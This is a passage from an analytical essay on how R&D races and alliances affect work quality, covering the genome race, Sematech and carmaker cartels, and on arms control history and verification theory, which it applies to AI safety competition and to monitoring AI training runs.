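Access to the data was a bigger problem. The public laboratories had agreed to post their sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research but charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it too, which everyone expected by 2003.

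Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied what happened to 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first, about 6 per cent of all known human genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals used 3 per cent of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

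That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. So Williams also followed the same genes over time, and found that research on them increased once Celera's restrictions ended. She then compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003, because earlier scientific interest did not predict a gene's group. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but knowledge about the second group stayed behind for years. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

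A restriction that lasted at most two years therefore had effects still visible long afterwards. Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, the benefit of having every gene sequenced earlier could outweigh the loss on 6 per cent of them. She suggests that a reward that left the data open, such as a public purchase of Celera's rights, might have worked better than either Celera with its restrictions or no Celera at all.

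The race sped up the sequencing of the human genome, but Celera restricted the use of its data because its investors needed something to sell. The public project limited the damage by continuing to sequence the same genes and releasing the data for free. If it had withdrawn to avoid duplicating Celera's work, the restrictions could have lasted much longer.

### Sematech and the meaning of lower spending

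Rivals can also avoid duplication by doing some of their research together. In 1987, as Japanese companies took a growing share of the chip market, 14 American semiconductor firms formed a research consortium, Sematech, to improve manufacturing methods. Each paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the US government provided about half of the $200 million annual budget. Members could still do as much of their own research as they liked.

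Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about how the Sematech consortium affected its members' research spending. The "commitment" hypothesis was that Sematech got firms to pay for research that benefited everyone and that each firm would otherwise have left to others. Total spending would then have risen by at most the $100 million that members contributed each year. The "sharing" hypothesis was that members stopped paying separately for the same experiments, so total spending would have fallen.

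Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of members and non-members of Sematech, a research consortium, among 71 American chip firms, using data from 1970 to 1993 and allowing for lasting differences between firms. Members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year relative to the others. Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence that members were sharing research, and added that sharing doesn't justify a public subsidy, since firms already profit from it.

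The estimate is shaky. It rests on only six of the 14 founding members, because the sample left out firms such as IBM whose main business was not chips. *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. The comparison also cannot show whether members cut their spending or non-members raised theirs in response.

Even if the fall was real, it may have happened because the members tried less hard. A simplified version of Irwin and Klenow's model shows why spending figures cannot settle which explanation is right. Suppose 14 equal firms each contribute 1 per cent of their sales and the government doubles the total, creating a pool worth 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If a tenth of the pooled work is as useful to a member as its own research, the member gains research worth 2.8 per cent of its sales for a contribution of 1 per cent. A firm that used to spend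 10 per cent of sales on research could then spend 8.2 per cent, including its contribution, and learn just as much. But a firm whose managers had grown complacent might also spend 8.2 per cent and learn less.

Evidence on results would distinguish the two, but Irwin and Klenow learned much less from their tests of profits, investment and productivity than from their test of spending. They also asked all 14 past and present Sematech members about their research budgets. Of the five that replied, three reported no change and two said that Sematech had made their research more efficient, which let them spend less. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million.

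Less duplication seems the more likely explanation. Members still competed for customers, so one that neglected its own research would have lost sales to the others and to Japanese producers. The consortium also had no power to stop a member from moving faster.

### Carmakers who agreed not to compete

American car buyers would pay for a faster car but seldom for cleaner exhaust, most of which other people breathed. In 1955 the carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. The agreement would spread any invention quickly, but it also prevented any company from gaining a lead by inventing one.

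In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and had agreed to install new devices only on a common date. According to the complaint, the companies agreed early in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices made by outside firms, and the approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

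The case never came to trial. In the autumn of 1969, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides. It barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents free to anyone who asked. They admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, so most of the evidence was never tested in court. The episode in California is still useful evidence, because the carmakers changed their view of what was possible within months of outsiders offering an alternative.

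The European Commission had firmer evidence in July 2021, when it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for a cartel with Daimler. All three had admitted taking part. The case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills, both of which drivers dislike.

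The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills and average AdBlue consumption. They could have cleaned exhaust beyond the legal minimum, but each now knew that the others would not compete for customers by doing so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

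This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that restricted technical development without fixing prices or dividing markets. It did not have to prove how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been, because European law forbids agreements whose object is to restrict competition, regardless of their effect. The Commission also accepted that some of the companies' cooperation was legitimate, including work on a standard filler neck for the tank and on the quality of the liquid. Those agreements helped drivers refill any car and did not limit how well a company could clean its exhaust.

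### When races and alliances do harm

These cases suggest that races reduce quality where quality is hard to see, and that alliances slow work where their members gain from delay. The claim about alliances is better supported than the one about races.

The quality of protein structures is unusually easy to measure, since any crystallographer can compare two resolutions, yet competition still made the structures worse. Visible quality protects against haste only if the people who hand out rewards care about it enough. Journals and colleagues gave most of the credit to whoever finished first, so researchers gained more from finishing first with a slightly lower-resolution structure than from finishing second with a better one. Similarly, publishing a safety score would probably do little to prevent haste in developing a product whose buyers cared mainly about getting the newest version.

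How easily people can repair hasty work also matters. The genome draft was full of gaps, but everyone knew about them and the public project had a plan and a budget for closing them. There was no such plan for the poor protein structures, which would improve only if another team thought the protein worth solving again.

The second half of the rule fits all the alliances described here. The carmakers gained from delay because pollution controls cost money and won few customers. The public genome laboratories gained nothing from delay and beat their early targets. Sematech's members faced foreign competitors. The carmakers delayed because they agreed, but delay can also come from conflict, as in standards committees where each firm holds out for its own design.

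Four alliances are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. Public money paid for the genome project and half of Sematech, while carmakers had to pay for pollution controls themselves. Regulators investigate alliances they suspect of harm, so the record may underrepresent harmless cooperation between carmakers. Still, the rule explains why nobody should expect a single answer about whether cooperation reduces urgency. Cooperation removes the urgency that comes from fear of a rival, and the effect on the work depends on what other reasons the members have to do it.

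### Which condition fits AI safety

AI safety has features of both the protein races and the carmakers' agreements. Hill and Stein expect racing to harm quality when competitors agree about which projects are valuable, lose a lot by coming second and could do better work with more time. AI companies clearly agree that more capable models are valuable. They lose something by coming second, though several sell competing models profitably enough to attract investment, and AI companies may overestimate the loss as the biologists did. More time would also improve the testing of a finished model, but it would help less with an alignment problem that needed a new idea, because no one can plan when that idea will come.

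Safety is harder to measure than the quality of a protein structure, because no archive can calculate a score for the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. If competition lowered quality in a field with objective scores, we should expect it to put at least as much pressure on safety in AI, unless regulators, insurers or customers reward safety.

Whether an alliance would help depends on the kind of safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so a company that neglected this reliability would lose business. Joint research on it would resemble Sematech, the American chipmakers' research consortium. Precautions against rare catastrophes are closer to pollution controls, because they cost money, may delay a release and mainly protect people who are not customers. Companies in an alliance could therefore gain by agreeing that a safeguard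 was not yet feasible, or that none of them would offer more than the legal minimum.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect. A carmaker's executives could avoid exhaust fumes by living upwind of the traffic, but AI developers could not escape a system that nobody controlled. Developers who believe in that danger therefore have a reason for caution that carmakers never had.

AI companies could share test results and dangerous findings, as the genome laboratories shared sequences, while each decides for itself when to adopt a safeguard and what to tell regulators about it. Their joint safety work would deserve more suspicion if they began making those decisions together.

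Someone who wants AI development to slow down might view the carmakers' agreements more favourably, because they show that rivals can hold back a technology for years, as a moratorium on more capable models would require. But the American companies' delay collapsed once outsiders could supply the devices, which was good for pollution control. If a developer in another country, or one that had refused to sign, entered the field during an AI moratorium, it would restart the race.

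## Arms control treaties as limits on a continuing rivalry

Governments that sign an arms control treaty usually keep competing in areas the treaty does not restrict. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that many also choose the limits with that competition in mind. Each side may therefore hope that the limits will favour it.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Maurer sorts the arguments for arms control by what their supporters believe causes war. Some blame arms manufacturers, military establishments and the attitudes they encourage, so they want disarmament, meaning treaties that shrink arsenals and weaken the organisations that build them. They often support a narrow treaty as a step towards a broader one. Many of them praised the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty for eliminating a whole class of weapons, although it bound only two countries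 and covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Others blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Like Schelling and Halperin, they seek stability by limiting those weapons and leaving alone the ones that can survive an attack. On this view, missile submarines are acceptable because an enemy cannot easily find them. Missile defences are dangerous because a country that could stop a weakened retaliation might be tempted to attack first. They usually want permanent treaties because they think the danger lies in the weapons themselves.

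People who blame aggressive states want treaties that give peaceful states an advantage. Such a treaty might set stricter limits for the adversary, or steer the competition towards areas where their country is stronger. They expect their country to leave the treaty once it stops helping.

Maurer does not choose between these views, because the evidence about what causes war is too mixed. Countries negotiated a great deal about arms between the world wars and fought anyway, while the superpowers armed heavily and never fought each other directly. He argues instead that the treaties likely to last longest serve several aims and can adapt as conditions change, because a government usually contains supporters of more than one aim. Those supporters don't have to get what they want at the same time.

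### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power. They also agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Tons for every 10 American tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 10 |
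| Britain | 525,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 3.3 |

Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan made a similar promise about its outlying islands. Without well-equipped docks nearby, an American fleet would have struggled to use its full advantage close to Japan. Maurer therefore finds that both sides gained, since the United States could have more battleships and Japan had a stronger position in Northeast Asia. The terms also promoted stability, because each navy was safer in its own waters.

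The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruiser tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those caps. No comparable treaty limited the armies or air forces of the First World War's victors.

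In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade while other kinds of arming continued. They attribute the treaties' collapse to political change in Japan and Germany. Maurer notes that both countries had also cheated on their arms control commitments. Limits on battleships could reassure a navy that feared falling behind, but they gave Japan's leaders little reason to abandon expansion in China after deciding on it.

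### The ABM Treaty and SALT I

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. President Lyndon Johnson proposed limiting them, because a race would be expensive and he feared conservatives would punish him for holding back alone. Moscow agreed to talk too late for him to reach a deal. His successor, Richard Nixon, took over the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and in May 1972 he and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The ABM Treaty was permanent, and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles was to last five years.

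| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, later 1 | 2, later 1 |
| Launchers for long-range land-based missiles | about 1,050 | about 1,600 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656, or 710 if it retired older launchers | 740, or 950 if it retired older launchers |

Soviet leaders worried most about American missile defences, which drew on better electronics than their own. They had also been building missiles quickly, and a treaty between equals would turn that effort into diplomatic prestige. Nixon wanted to cap the Soviet build-up but could not count on Congress to match it, because the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending. The Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard, his missile defence system, only when the vice-president broke a tie. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that by late 1970 Nixon had little to show for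 his policies on Vietnam or China and needed a success. Cameron judges that the agreements were the best Nixon could get, though Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about them.

Pentagon officials pursued advantage through the arms control talks. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computing and manufacturing would eventually produce far better missile defences than the Soviets could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a dozen Safeguard sites. When Congress resisted, he and Packard began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to as few sites as Congress might fund for the United States. This put them on the same side as diplomats who thought missile defence was dangerous for everyone. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and the Soviets accepted the idea almost at once.

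Congress then seemed willing to pay for more sites, as long as they protected missile fields in the Midwest, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. American negotiators spent much of the next year asking for four sites to the Soviets' one, and later for two to one. The Pentagon next proposed placing thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality.

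The treaty set equal limits, but both countries could still test defences at agreed ranges and research new kinds, and either could leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Some American officials had wanted a complete ban, which would have made cheating easier to spot. At the Pentagon, Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep the option of building a large system later.

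The Interim Agreement counted launchers, so a missile with ten warheads counted the same as a missile with one. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The Nixon administration told critics that the United States would make up for the Soviet lead in launchers by having about 3,200 of these warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the Soviet SS-18 later carried up to ten. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, one SS-18 could in theory destroy five missiles on the ground. The rivalry had moved into a technology that gave an advantage to the side that struck first, and advocates of stability had most wanted to prevent such an advantage.

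Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while neglecting accuracy, speed and warheads per target. Cameron is more forgiving, arguing that new American weapons reassured allies such as West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted their own nuclear weapons. Historians still dispute whether West Germany seriously considered building them, so it is hard to know how much danger this reassurance averted.

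The Interim Agreement expired on schedule, but the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s it gained support from advocates of disarmament, who thought neither side would make deep cuts while the other had defences. It also survived a clear breach when the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Washington stayed in the treaty and signed the INF Treaty before the two governments had settled the matter.

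By the late 1990s many American critics of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty thought that missile defence was ready for serious testing and that smaller hostile states made it necessary. Russia refused to loosen the limits, and the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. Maurer sees this as in some ways what the Pentagon had planned in 1972, because the treaty had held back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. His evidence is detailed on American motives but much thinner on the Soviet side. The treaty may also have lasted so long simply because nobody could build a missile defence good enough to justify leaving it.

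### Why arms control is rare

Arms control is rare, which is puzzling if limits can save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman attribute its rarity to what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance. They think each side's fear that the other will cheat is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors look.

In their model, state B can promise state A that it will not arm. If B arms secretly, it succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*, and its success is obvious to everyone. If it hasn't yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total benefit of the agreement to the two states, *G* what B would gain by arming successfully and *k* the cost of trying. If the periods are short enough to ignore the cost of waiting, A can offer B enough to keep its promise when

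[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose when A discovers its cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 20, *k* is 1 and *S* is 5. A then needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the attempt in each period. If B learns to arm faster and *λ* rises to 0.25, A needs a chance of about 73 per cent.

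Satellites and spies may let A detect cheating often enough to accept a treaty. If they don't, B has to open its territory to inspectors, who may then learn where its defences are weak. Suppose A needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but access that gave it even a 40 per cent chance would reveal enough that it would rather attack or build up its own forces. B cannot safely allow that much access, so they make no agreement even though both would like one. If another inspection method reveals less about B's other forces, and B can safely allow access up to the 60 per cent level, any level between 50 and 60 per cent will work.

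Without this trade-off, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. B could allow perfect monitoring at no risk. Neither state would be militarily worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. But like the race models, this one leaves out domestic politics, so it cannot represent someone like Laird and a diplomat supporting the same treaty for opposite reasons.

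### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden such work before, so spies and satellites could not provide it. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to bring him down. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

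Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that there would have been no war without the trade-off goes further than the evidence allows. As they acknowledge, Iraq planned to resume its programmes after sanctions ended, and some American officials may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspections is much stronger, because it includes recordings of his own meetings.

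Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because conscripts could return to their units and a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany and feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the stocks.

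The Cold War evidence comes from comparing failed negotiations with similar ones that succeeded. The superpowers could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they signed SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the spy satellites developed in between, which let each side count the other's silos without entering its territory.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were too small and mobile for satellites alone to verify compliance. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. They later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

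Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said at the time to judge how dangerous inspections were. These statements may be unreliable, because an official who dislikes a treaty, or has something embarrassing to hide, can also say that inspections would endanger the country.

The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, after adjusting for inflation, which shows that the cases matter. The figure covers everything the states spent in these races, including money for weapons that nobody tried to limit, so it does not measure how much of the spending resulted from fear of inspection.

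### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines which technologies worsen the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. It considers how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

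| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits possible with restricted inspections or none, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible with close inspection, as with nuclear technology | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons and modern satellites |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. The officials still saw a benefit in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

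Space technology moved from the group best suited to arms control to the group least suited to it. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the 1970s the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle but could not easily prove harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

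Vaynman and Volpe call the group with the worst prospects a "dead zone". To avoid choosing convenient examples, they examined all 24 technologies they counted as modern weapons or weapon platforms, which gave them 29 episodes because some technologies changed group over time. Five episodes were in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because states could not properly verify compliance. But a theory is harder to disprove if both a missing agreement and a weak one count as support for it. Only two episodes were in the group with the best prospects, and both depended heavily on the same two superpowers.

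### Political change as an opening

Technology changes slowly, so it cannot fully explain why rivals sign a treaty in one year and not the year before. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because rivals become less sure what that country will do.

Suppose that a state would gain 4 points from an agreement with a rival that kept its word. If the rival cheated, the state would lose 6 points without inspections, or 1 if inspectors caught the cheating early. If the state sees only a 10 per cent chance that the rival will keep its word, it expects to lose half a point even with inspections, so it doesn't sign. If a new leader takes over the rival and the state raises its estimate to 50 per cent, it expects to gain 1.5 points with inspections and to lose 1 without them.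 The state will now sign if the agreement includes inspections, and it doesn't have to believe that the new leader is probably honest.

Upheaval can also push friendlier states into an agreement. Two governments that trusted each other's restraint may never have made a written agreement. If one becomes less predictable, the other may want a formal one, with some exchange of information, as a hedge.

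Vaynman opens with a meeting between President Reagan and his advisers in a Miami hotel in September 1987. They argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification the INF Treaty needed. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the 1986 elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. The American side is well documented, but precise accounts of what Soviet leaders made of Reagan's troubles are scarce, so Vaynman has to infer their views.

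She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The list includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of voluntary agreements is smaller. Political change is far more common than arms control, and most changes of leader pass without a treaty. Her theory concerns the average effect of upheaval, so a single treaty or missed opportunity cannot confirm or refute it.

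Her argument counts against waiting for better relations before negotiating. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers signed SALT I during a thaw but negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense.

### Several explanations for one treaty

The success of SALT I has at least three explanations. Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves changed. The Soviets had launched rockets for space and for war from similar pads, but by the late 1960s they were putting the military ones in underground silos. Cameron and Maurer point to Congress and the Vietnam War. All of them may be right, since better monitoring could make a treaty possible and domestic politics could make Nixon want one. But researchers can't tell from a single success how much each cause mattered. They would need to compare cases in which only monitoring improved with cases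 in which only domestic politics became more favourable to a treaty.

Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differed in period, weapons and type of government, and found officials worrying about inspectors in all of them. This is good evidence that fear of exposure can block an agreement both sides might otherwise want. It is weaker evidence about how often that fear is the main obstacle, because the three settings may not be typical.

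Maurer's rule about lasting treaties has even less support, because he follows only the ABM Treaty closely. The Washington treaty also served more than one purpose, but it ended after 14 years. A proper test of the rule would check whether short-lived treaties had fewer kinds of supporters than long-lived ones, but almost any treaty that gets through a large government will have several kinds.

### Monitoring the training of AI

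Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because inspectors who examined the software closely enough to tell military from civilian systems could also learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI rather than which systems they possess. Other states can observe an attack more easily than they can inspect a model, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

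Daley (2026) thinks an agreement on training is more feasible because the data centres it needs are hard to hide, a point Katzke and Futerman also made. *Proving the Negative* considers a pact in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Neither side would have to stop training, but each would have warning of the other's large runs.

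Even this modest pact would face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which data centres do secret work and how a company trains its models. Better analysis, including by AI, would help monitors both catch cheating and extract such secrets. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. More efficient training methods could also let a developer stay below the limit and still produce a model that the limit was meant to catch.

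Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that confirms compliance, reveals as little else as possible, and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six small verification tasks. Daley admits that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined government.

The agreement also assumes that both sides want warning. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because neither superpower expected to escape the other's retaliation, so each could accept rough equality. Daley concedes that AI may offer no such basis for restraint. A country that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly would lose by giving its rival time to react, and better sensors would not change that. He therefore thinks his pact is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

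Arms control doesn't require equality. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state seeking nuclear superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that recognises its lead. The Washington treaty left Japan with a smaller fleet, but one that could still protect its home waters. A country facing a permanent monopoly in AI might have no comparable protection, and so no reason to sign a treaty that gave up its chance of catching up.

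### US and Russian forces without a treaty

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It was failing before it ended. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports that the United States and Russia had informally agreed to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

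Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Trump turned him down, and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts. China has little incentive to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

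Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. At the start of December, no negotiations were under way in any format.

The Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. A freeze on launchers alone would let them add warheads to existing missiles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of their missile launchers.

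## Whether arms control makes states complacent

Opponents of a treaty sometimes accept its terms but expect that, once it is signed, voters will relax and legislators will cut the military budget, leaving the country weaker when its rival breaks the agreement. Other observers expect a treaty to increase spending on whatever it does not restrict.

### Lulling and stimulating

In *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, collected examples of the claim that arms control lulls states into complacency. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told senators in 1963 that a pact hailed as peace often proves to be "a first step on the path to disaster". The strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé objected that the treaty under discussion had led people to think they were entering a period of détente. He later predicted that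 the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would finish off NATO. When President Reagan was considering cuts in long-range weapons, the writer Norman Podhoretz warned that they would repeat the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, with democracies cutting their forces while totalitarian states built up theirs.

Arms control might reduce a state's willingness to notice cheating as well as its military effort. An article held by the Reagan Library argued that Western democracies come to value the arms control process more than its results or the other side's compliance. A speaker from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told American diplomats that governments may ignore violations because admitting one would force them to choose between leaving the treaty, rearming and going to war. He cited inspectors in Germany after the First World War, who are said to have played down its rearmament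 because their governments did not want to know. Officials who ignore violations for this reason may recognise the danger but fear having to act on it.

A treaty can increase military spending. A limit on one weapon frees money and engineers for others, and generals or legislators may demand new programmes in return for their support. Governments also use negotiations to justify weapons they can later trade away. Bunn (1990) concedes this last point in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*. His concession makes the point somewhat more credible because he was defending arms control and edited the Arms Control Association's magazine.

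The two claims predict different things:

| What to examine | If a treaty lulls | If a treaty stimulates |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons it limits | The state stays well below the limit | The state builds up to the limit |
| Weapons it leaves free | Spending falls below earlier plans | Spending rises above earlier plans |
| Monitoring of the rival | Budgets and attention shrink | Budgets and attention grow |

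The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones studied both effects in a chapter of Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned. The volume's cases include the 1963 test ban, both rounds of the SALT negotiations, and efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Foreign Affairs* summarised its evidence as showing that treaties had not lulled the United States into spending less on defence, but "quite the contrary". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987), one contributor described a "balloon theory" of arms control, in which squeezing the arms race in one place makes it bulge in another. His example is the switch from adding missiles to adding warheads after SALT I.

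This is strong evidence against the claim that treaties regularly shrink military budgets. It is weaker evidence that treaties made the budgets grow, because the Soviet build-up of the 1970s would have pushed American spending up anyway. Some officials also believe that weapons spending brings rivals into negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* questions whether this link is strong, but if it exists, high spending around the time of a treaty could be partly a cause of the treaty rather than a result.

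### The test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Officials who wanted to test small battlefield weapons pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to start again (National Security Archive, 2003). Both superpowers resumed testing in 1961.

In June 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a ban on all nuclear tests unless it exempted explosions too small to detect and provided for inspections. The following month they considered a Soviet proposal for a ban that would allow underground testing. They noted that such a ban would not need on-site inspection, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Exempting underground tests therefore removed the main obstacle to verification and let the weapons programmes continue.

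American, British and Soviet representatives initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and their foreign ministers signed it eleven days later. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls it the Cold War rivals' first important formal agreement on arms control.

General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still had doubts. In his *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963), he asked the secretary of state how far the treaty would reduce tension and restrain the arms race. He also asked why Moscow, which had rejected similar offers since 1959, now wanted a ban.

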